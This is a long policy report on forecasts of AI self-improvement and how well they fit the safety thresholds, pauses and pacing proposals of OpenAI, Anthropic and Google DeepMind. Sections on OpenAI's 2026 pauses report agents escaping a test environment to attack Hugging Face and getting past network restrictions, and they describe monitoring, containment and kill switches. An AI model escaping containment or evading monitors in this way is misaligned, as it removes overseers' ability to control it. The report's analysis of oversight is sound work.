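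A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the benchmarks. Naam also found that the gap was growing, so the delay may be growing too.

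Epoch AI's capability index also rose quickly in late 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. In November, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which is most of a year's growth in about three months. This rise is some evidence of faster progress, but a few months of data doesn't establish a new trend, and Google's own index showed no acceleration.

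### Whether the forecasts serve the companies

Critics suspect that early dates help companies raise money and influence policy. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which called for the option to pause AI development, a few days after filing confidentially to sell shares. It had recently raised money at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

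The timing alone doesn't prove much, because a company that raises money this often will publish most things near some financial event. But Anthropic does have an incentive to say that powerful AI is close. It included its March 2025 forecast in a request for government action, which seems more urgent if the forecast is right. The errors in Amodei's statements about the 90% prediction also favoured him.

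Insiders have seen models that the public hasn't, which deserves some weight but doesn't guarantee that their forecasts are accurate. Pachocki, for example, based his forecast of further large jumps on unpublished results. METR's staff saw internal data for their assessment, which supported Anthropic's claim that its research was speeding up. But Amodei presumably had better data on Anthropic's code than anyone at Redwood Research, and his account of it was still less accurate than theirs.

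Another reply is that the people making the forecasts are asking for limits on their own work. In *Import AI 467*, Clark described a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Companies that only wanted to impress investors would have little reason to ask for this. Still, the request doesn't restrict them until somebody acts on it, and limits that apply equally to everyone could help today's leading companies stay ahead.

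Commercial incentives also don't explain the pattern of forecasts very well. Google has as much reason as its rivals to impress investors, yet it reported no significant acceleration. The AI Futures Project sells no models and has the earliest dates, although its reputation is tied to a scenario set in 2027. Commercial motives are still a good reason to give unsupported remarks less weight. The Redwood Research author, for instance, said they believed the specific, precise claims in the technical reports Anthropic publishes with its models, but put little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements.

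## Whether the forecasts fit the companies' safety plans

AI research could be automated early and progress could still be gradual. If an automated researcher arrived in March 2028 and progress continued at its 2025 speed, developers would have as long to test each new model as they did in 2025. The forecasts conflict with the companies' safety plans only if the automated researcher then makes progress much faster. All three companies' policies rely on having time between one level of ability and the next, and automated research could shorten that time.

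How serious this is depends on what each company assumes about pace. Their assumptions differ more than the shared label "gradualist" suggests.

### OpenAI's continuous world

OpenAI states its assumption most openly, in its 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous world", developers can only practice for that moment by treating today's models with more caution than their abilities seem to call for, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In this "continuous world", developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

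OpenAI calls the resulting method iterative deployment. The company releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and designs the next safeguards based on what it learns. OpenAI considered the steady improvement of models good for safety because the public could adjust along the way. In the same post, it expected AGI's transformative effects to begin "within a few years", so it was already combining an early date with gradual progress. It also said it was "open to being wrong about our expectation on how progress will unfold".

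"Gradualist" is a fair description of this plan. Automated research would weaken it even if progress didn't speed up much, because a company can put a model to work on its successor months before the model's release. The successor may then be well advanced before anyone has learned from the public's use of the first model. Some of the most important lessons may also come before release. For example, the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

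### Where OpenAI would halt

OpenAI sets the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security controls. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, for which OpenAI gave two signs. The early sign is an agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The late sign is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step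 from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards and security controls.

OpenAI said it wanted the earlier level, High, because Critical self-improvement would require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and the company would need to have made "significant progress" on them by the time it reached High. It was therefore assuming that enough time would pass between the two levels to complete the remaining work.

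Going by OpenAI's forecast, that might be about 18 months. The company announced its research intern in September 2026 and wants an automated researcher by March 2028. If that system is fully automated, as Pachocki first described it, it will come very close to the definition of Critical, though one that needs human supervision might fall short. Either way, OpenAI has set a date for building something close to the level at which its own policy would require it to stop. It can meet that date and follow the policy if it settles the Critical safeguards first, but in 2025 it had not yet written the standard for them.

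OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at Critical in any category, so no earlier model had reached that level in self-improvement. When OpenAI announced its intern five days later, it published extensive data on how agents help its researchers but did not compare it with either self-improvement threshold. Whether the agents already amount to a mid-career engineer for every researcher depends largely on how one reads "highly performant".

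### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". In August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In 2025 it had expected to update that framework before any model reached Critical, but when it announced the rewrite it already had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level.

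OpenAI has also moved its checks to earlier stages. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called that an aspiration, because each level of ability brings new complexity, and it was still working on a framework to make the practice official. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release.

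These changes address the weakness in iterative deployment, because a company that checks a model during training doesn't have to wait for the public to find its faults. The changes don't yet fix the self-improvement threshold.

### Whether the Critical threshold would work

The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold takes effect too late, that OpenAI alone decides when it has reached the threshold, and that nobody can measure it.

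By the post's estimate, about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the late sign appeared. That is right if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the old pace would produce 35 months of progress. If it means three, the figure is 15 months, which is still a lot of progress to allow before halting. The early sign could prompt a halt sooner, but OpenAI has not said what test would show that a research agent is superhuman.

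On who decides, the post points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety report with no outside evaluators. Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have since begun assessing OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026. This is an improvement, but assessing those areas does not establish whether research has become five times as fast.

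The difficulty of measurement became clear the same month, when OpenAI released figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) on how well its models predict text they haven't seen. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. Pachocki wants all developers to compare their models this way and base shared safety standards on the results. METR's staff analysed the figures for 13 models and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes progress on this measure as about seven times as fast as before.

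That is more than the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition, and it has lasted for several months, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has crossed the threshold. Perplexity reflects pre-training, whereas a step like the one from o1 to o3 depends heavily on reinforcement learning. The text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the trend may not hold for other subjects. And a model counts as Critical only if it causes the speed-up itself, whereas larger training runs might explain much of this one. Outsiders can't show that OpenAI hasn't crossed the threshold either, because OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement precisely enough.

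The forum post proposes a simpler rule, which is to halt when an independent body finds that AI succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person two months. If the trend in METR's November figures continues, the best models would reach that threshold in about October 2027, five months before OpenAI's date for its automated researcher. The rule is clear, but benchmark tasks are much tidier than research, so it might require a halt well before AI could do the research. Its supporters could reasonably prefer halting too early to halting too late.

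### Anthropic's two years in one

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Version 2.1, from March 2025, had two levels for AI research. At the first, a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. At the second, it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic defined this as making two years of progress in one, measured at the average pace from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year over that period, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year (35 × 35 = 1,225).

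At the first level, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the most immediate risks of a model pursuing its own goals. At the second level, it also needed much stronger security against model theft.

The label "gradualist" fits Anthropic's policy less well than OpenAI's. Anthropic expects to raise its safeguards one level at a time, but one of those levels is defined by a sudden speed-up. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic described three possible futures and wrote that the two in which AI development keeps speeding up would "leave far less room for preparation".

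Anthropic's threshold should take effect earlier than OpenAI's, because it is set at a doubling in the speed of AI progress rather than a fivefold increase. This fits Anthropic's forecasts, which are also earlier. Clark gives at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its successor by the end of 2028, and progress would probably have doubled in speed before AI reached that point.

Anthropic's pace of progress may already have doubled. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for earlier models. METR's November assessment put Anthropic's progress at about twice its previous speed and tentatively credited AI with around 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of double, but the estimate is very uncertain. METR also compared Anthropic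 with its own recent past rather than with the years from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic is therefore close to the threshold, but no one can say whether it has crossed it.

The biggest change of 2026 was to Anthropic's promise to pause if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. In version 3 of its policy, which took effect in February, Anthropic stopped making this promise unconditionally and separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

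### Google DeepMind's approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's plan contains the most careful statement about pace. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues list the assumptions behind the company's safety research. One is "approximate continuity", which means that AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly as long as the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow fairly gradually. If this holds, researchers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and see which methods are starting to fail.

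Shah and colleagues assume no limit on how much AI can progress in a month or a year. They allow that AI could automate research and that this could speed up research further, which might leave people very little time to notice problems and respond. Part of their response is to have AI do more of the safety work. They also favour safety methods that developers can quickly add to existing training, because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030.

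In this plan, Shah and colleagues assume that AI will advance in steps small enough to manage, but not that there will be time to pause between them.

The assumption of approximate continuity has a weak point, because research effort is one of the inputs to AI progress. If a company switched on an automated researcher and ran 100,000 copies, its research effort could rise many times over within days. The assumption would not rule out a sudden jump in AI capabilities in that case, because the input itself would have jumped. It is safer to rely on if automation arrives one task at a time, as it has so far.

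The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets two thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research. AI reaches the acceleration threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the automation threshold when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The company also extended its safety reviews for these thresholds to large-scale use by its own staff. This is sensible, since a model that automates research could be dangerous even if it is never released to customers.

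Google's October 2026 report found that there was no significant acceleration and that people were still involved throughout, which puts Gemini 4 Argon below both levels. But the press paraphrased Kavukcuoglu as saying in an interview that self-improvement was a major factor in faster progress. If that is right, the acceleration level is nearer than the report suggests.

| Company | Earlier threshold for AI research | Later threshold | Position in 2026 |
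|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every researcher in effect has a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automated research, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | First Critical model in September, for cybersecurity |
| Anthropic | AI can do an entry-level remote researcher's whole job (2025 version) | Two years of progress in one | Later threshold not crossed, by its own judgment in April |
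| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than before | AI can replace any Google team that improves AI | No significant acceleration found in October |

### How much change fits between two reviews

If a company reviews its safeguards every three months and progress becomes four times as fast, each review will have to cover as much change as used to happen in a year.

| Pace of progress | Change between three-monthly reviews, at the old rate | How often to review to keep this at three months' worth |
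|---|---|---|
| As before | 3 months | Every 13 weeks |
| 2 times (Anthropic's threshold) | 6 months | Every 6 to 7 weeks |
| 4 times | 1 year | About every 3 weeks |
| 5 times (OpenAI's Critical level) | 15 months | Every 2 to 3 weeks |

Three weeks is a very short time for people to examine a frontier model. METR's team spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic. At four times the old pace, about ten months' worth of change would happen in those 11 weeks, so the team's description of the company would be partly out of date by the time they finished.

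Companies can speed up part of the review. OpenAI relies mainly on automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, and adds "deep dives" such as laboratory studies and attacks by expert testers. It adopted this approach because it was already releasing models more often. Suppose a review takes ten weeks, and AI can do eight weeks of that work ten times as fast. The review would then take 2.8 weeks and just fit into the three-week interval. But the human reviewers would spend about two weeks out of every three on reviews, instead of two out of every 13.

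A reviewer depends on staff who can explain what they built and why, and that understanding may be the scarcest thing a review needs. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee describing days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", though one remark proves little about a company.

### Thresholds depend on ability, not on dates

The best defense of the policies is that none of this matters, because a threshold takes effect when a model reaches a certain ability, whether that takes three years or three weeks. That is largely right about the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's rule to halt at Critical, for example, contains no date.

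It is less right about the tests a company uses to learn how capable its models are. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months' worth of improvements in post-training and related methods. The first trigger would come sooner if progress sped up. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues use, a fourfold increase takes about seven months, and at double the speed it would take about three and a half. The second trigger would stay at six months, because Anthropic had no better measure of those improvements than calendar time. If progress doubled in speed, a year's worth of improvements at the earlier pace would arrive in those six months. Risk reports every three to six months have the same limitation, unless the company also reports whenever a new model is much more capable.

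Safeguards also take time to build. Suppose that at the old pace a company takes two years to get from one threshold to the next, and needs 18 months to prepare the safeguards for the second. It finishes with six months to spare. If progress becomes four times as fast but the safeguards still take 18 months, the company reaches the next threshold after six months and the safeguards are a year late. A policy based on ability still works, but it requires the company to stop for a year, so it depends on the company's willingness to wait while its rivals may be catching up.

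Halting work on one model may not slow the research much either. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to higher-security environments because of its suspected cybersecurity abilities. Over the following week, the GPU allocation for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. Total use hardly changed, and OpenAI concluded that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The restrictions did what OpenAI wanted for one risky model, but self-improvement comes from a whole research organisation, and its researchers can continue much of the same work with a slightly weaker model.

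### Automated researchers can work on alignment

The more hopeful reply is that whatever speeds up AI research will speed up safety research too. All three companies count on this to some degree. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* repeats the company's plan to build an automated researcher and use it to work on the alignment problem.

The hope has some basis. Pachocki points out that progress on alignment has usually come together with general progress. Learning from human feedback was key to training the first AI assistants, and reasoning models made it possible to monitor a chain of thought. He also doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, people will soon find a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations. On this view, a company would slow its own safety research by holding back its models.

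But alignment work is harder to automate. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that safety often depends on context and is harder to measure, and therefore to optimise, than abilities such as solving maths problems. Pachocki added in 2026 that current training methods improve easily measured abilities fastest. Automated research should therefore speed up capabilities before alignment. The evidence so far is consistent with this. Claude agents did well on a safety problem that came with a scoring rubric, while the models in TASTE were poor judges of safety proposals.

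Even a modest difference in how much AI speeds up capabilities and safety research adds up. If AI makes capabilities research four times as fast but can do this for only two-thirds of safety research, Amdahl's law gives safety research a twofold speed-up overall. Every three months, capabilities research would then make the progress that used to take a year, while safety research would make only six months' worth, so the gap between them would grow by six months.

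Another problem is that people must check whether an automated alignment researcher can be trusted before a company can rely on its results, and this checking is itself alignment work. People can check some kinds of output without trusting the system that produced it, such as a computer-checked proof or a monitor that catches planted faults. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That would help human reviewers, but a reviewer that misses about two-thirds of such bugs can't replace them.

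Fortune reported that some people hope self-improvement will bring a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear that alignment won't keep up with other abilities. OpenAI shares the hope, and its September post gave automated alignment research as one reason to build the system. In the same post, however, OpenAI admitted that it "cannot assume" safety work will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. The admission is significant because OpenAI had good reason to make its plan look stronger.

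### Computing power limits the pace

The remaining reply is that experiments need chips, so even an unlimited supply of automated researchers couldn't speed up progress much. OpenAI and Anthropic both name computing power as a possible limit, and Pachocki sees most new algorithms as discoveries made while building larger computers.

This is a good argument against a 120-fold speed-up, but a weaker one against a fourfold speed-up, which is enough to cause the problem with reviews. METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the faster progress at Anthropic, so some acceleration is possible within today's limits. Computing power also limits safety work, because automated alignment researchers need chips for their experiments and would have to compete for them with the teams training the next model. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power even though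 the company had publicly promised it.

A chip shortage could help a gradualist plan if companies gave safety research priority in using the chips they had. None of the three thresholds requires companies to do this.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's forecasts don't fit the plan it published in 2025. That plan depends on steady progress and on learning from each release, but its chief scientist, Pachocki, expects models to increasingly drive their own development. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, by Kanchwala, reports that in November he also warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. That is before OpenAI's date for an automated researcher, and perhaps before it will have finished preparing for the Critical level.

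OpenAI seems to have recognised this. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In 2025 OpenAI expected progress to come in manageable steps, but it now proposes that developers make sure it does, which fits an early forecast much better. For this to work, OpenAI would need a self-improvement threshold that outsiders can measure and that takes effect well before research is five times as fast.

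### Anthropic

Anthropic's forecasts fit its thresholds but not its commitments. It predicted very rapid progress and chose a threshold that would detect it early. But by the time evidence grew that the threshold was close, the company had already withdrawn its promise to stop, even if rivals didn't, when its safeguards weren't ready. Its reason was that rivals would continue anyway, which may be right. Still, a gradualist plan most needs a pause when progress is very rapid, as Anthropic forecasts, and the company's policy no longer guarantees one.

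Kaplan's call in December 2026 to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight partly fills the gap. But it doesn't rule out research going several times as fast with people nominally in charge, and review intervals start to be a problem at that speed.

### Google DeepMind

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind has the forecasts that best fit its safety plan. Its leaders give later dates than its rivals do, its index shows a steady pace, and its safety researchers wrote assumptions that fast progress wouldn't contradict. If Hassabis is right that there is a 50% chance of AGI by about 2030, the company has somewhat longer to prepare than its rivals' forecasts would allow.

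Google DeepMind's plan is easier to defend partly because it requires less. Shah and colleagues can accept very little calendar time between generations because they expect AI to help with safety work, so the doubts about automated alignment research apply to them at least as much as to OpenAI. Google DeepMind could rely less on that help by limiting how quickly it increases the computing power that its research agents control. This would keep research effort growing gradually, which approximate continuity requires.

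## What the companies did and asked for as the dates came closer

Under their safety plans, the companies are supposed to slow down or stop if a model becomes more capable than its safeguards can handle. OpenAI did this several times between July and October 2026, for days or weeks at a time. Over the same months, employees of all three companies asked for a way for the companies to slow down together.

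### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. When OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, it shut down its container service, which provides the closed software environments where agents run code during training. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that might reach the internet. Some of this work soon resumed under tighter restrictions, and staff checked the rest one workload at a time. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

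The next restriction came from OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber abilities, and that it would slow development until it had the safeguards the framework requires, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that the slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the restrictions began.

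On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. It was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing new security measures in August. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that those measures were not enough. Micah Carroll, OpenAI's "RSI Preparedness Lead", said the company would not resume any inference for its most capable models until it had hardened its systems further.

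| Start (2026) | Cause | What OpenAI stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The attack on Hugging Face | The container service, and research work that could run code or reach the internet | Varied by workload |
| Late July | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 7 August | Signs of Critical cyber ability in Astra | Astra work outside high-security environments | Until each workload met the new standard |
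| 20 September | An agent's contact with an outside chatbot | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Until 1 October |

In September, OpenAI's monitors detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Under the August rules, staff were supposed to pause a job if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. During the 11-day halt, OpenAI looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers of its network.

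These pauses were too short to have much effect on OpenAI's long-term dates. Eleven days is about 2% of the 18 months between September 2026 and March 2028.

### Where the computing power went

When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, most of the computing power this freed went to other models. OpenAI's percentages imply that, for every 100 GPUs previously doing the kinds of reinforcement learning it analysed, the number working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, from about 25 to 10, while the total in use fell only to about 98.

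The data cover one week and one kind of training. Reinforcement learning had already fallen sharply after the July shutdown, before the 59.2% drop. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the Astra-class computing went to testing security and safety improvements, so part of the later drop may have happened because some of those tests had ended. Still, the rise in work on other models fits what researchers told OpenAI, which was that they had found other uses for the computing power.

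The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* said that the computing power had "moved rather than stopped". It said the data measured what a restriction achieves "inside one company that wanted it to work".

Pausing work on one model therefore does little to slow a company's research as a whole. To slow it, the company would have to leave the chips idle or decide in advance what else they may be used for.

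A company could reserve spare computing capacity for safety work. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment workloads to the new secure environments first. It also estimated that monitoring inference takes about 20% as much computing as the inference itself, so monitoring 100 GPUs would take the equivalent of about 20 more. Wider monitoring could use a lot of spare capacity, but only if the company set it aside before other teams claimed it.

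The September halt covered all of OpenAI's most capable models, which left fewer attractive uses for the computing power. OpenAI's figures end before then, so they can't show whether the broader halt slowed research more.

### The rules OpenAI adopted in November

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI turned many of its emergency measures into standing rules. The rules treat research, use by staff and public release as separate stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

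During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the monitor alerts security staff and the job stops automatically.

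OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out such stops. The system tracks every research job that runs a model and cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also cuts off output if it fails. 日本時事新聞 reported that the delay comes from stored permissions that take time to expire, and that OpenAI is working to eliminate it.

When OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before giving staff the model, it tests alignment, partly by replaying records of past work in Codex to see how the new model would behave. It then monitors all the model's activity. This stage is very important for automated research because an AI doing research would be much less useful without access to the company's code. Outsiders also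 test the most capable models before public release.

The new rules should make a repeat of September's long delay less likely. But the 35 seconds begin only once someone, or an automatic rule, has decided to stop the job. An internet connection is a clear trigger, but it is much harder to write an automatic rule that detects when a model's alignment is getting worse or when research is moving too fast for anyone to check. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them, so the final say stays within the organisation.

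### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026, before OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. The company expected to slow down or pause if there were systems to verify a pause and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Anthropic thought that one company could pause immediately, but that this would achieve "much less". The company would lose its place to a rival, and there would still be no wider process for deciding what to do. If the rival was also less careful, everyone might be less safe. This resembles what happened to OpenAI's chips in August, except that the work would move to another company instead of another model.

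A useful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought this would be harder than arms control because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips have many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Governments have built such arrangements for other technologies, including under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Anthropic wrote that these took decades, adding, "We don't have that long".

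The offer is weaker than the unconditional promise Anthropic dropped from its safety policy in February. The words "we expect" leave room for a change of mind, and the offer requires nothing until others have stopped. OpenAI's September halt did not come close to meeting the conditions, because OpenAI stopped alone, for 11 days, to repair its own systems.

Anthropic's argument is also incomplete, because a pause by one company can do more than change who is ahead. OpenAI's August restrictions produced the best public data on how computing power moves when a company limits a model, and that data could help anyone designing a joint pause.

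### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July, eight days after OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

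The statement argues that no company or country can slow the field alone, so the means to do so jointly should exist before anyone needs them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement does not call for anyone to stop or pause now.

A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, nearly a quarter of them (267) anonymous. By the next day more than 1,200 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included several of the people whose forecasts this report discusses, such as Pachocki, Clark and Kaplan. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also listed Leike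 and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer.

Altman told reporters that OpenAI, as a company, had also helped to shape the wording of the employees' statement, and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In its own statement, OpenAI placed that need "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Nearly six weeks after the employees' statement, Pachocki was calling for voluntary slowdowns much sooner.

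Google DeepMind has taken part mainly through its employees, including senior ones. Under its safety policy, it has less reason to slow down than its rivals do, because its October report found no significant acceleration in AI research. Evidence of a substantial speed-up would make the policy's question of whether to slow down arise sooner.

### Agreeing on a limit

In September, OpenAI renewed its calls for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements for the few companies at the frontier. Lehane also called for shared international standards for when development should slow or stop, and wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it was safe, and that safety standards should come first even if they slowed progress. Kanchwala, in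 *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman also supported independent auditors that month but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

In November, Pachocki proposed a way to set such a limit. Developers would agree on a level of log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would not go below it until their monitoring had reached a specified milestone. On OpenAI's internal test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began solving one hard mathematics problem after another at about 0.76. 苏 (2026) reports in *OpenAI又想叫暂停* that Pachocki expects models to have abilities that nobody can yet foresee at 0.68 to 0.70.

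At the pace METR's staff measured for 2026, about 0.156 a year, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. A limit meant to come before that range would need to be agreed very soon. But OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the monitoring test, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) noted.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and raised two problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. And if developers capped only pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. Perplexity can miss large differences in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored about 0.904, but Anthropic's capability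 index gives them 127 and 142.5, because o1 gained its extra ability after pre-training.

A shared set of text that no company had trained on would solve much of the first problem. The second is more serious because it is another case of effort moving to whatever a limit leaves out. Pachocki's proposal partly accounts for this, since OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Kaplan also favoured having outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they could notice a shift that would not show up in a single score.

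According to the Rupture Brief, the essay that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November included no outside verifier or government overseer. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had presented three proposals for pacing to employees. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

### How governments responded

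State legislators gave the most direct official reply to the calls for pacing. In a letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and wanted it to last until safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for more capable systems.

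This gave the task back to the companies, whose employees had asked the government five weeks earlier to help build the tools. It also suggests that the state laws don't control the pace of development. If they did, the people who wrote them would have had less need to ask.

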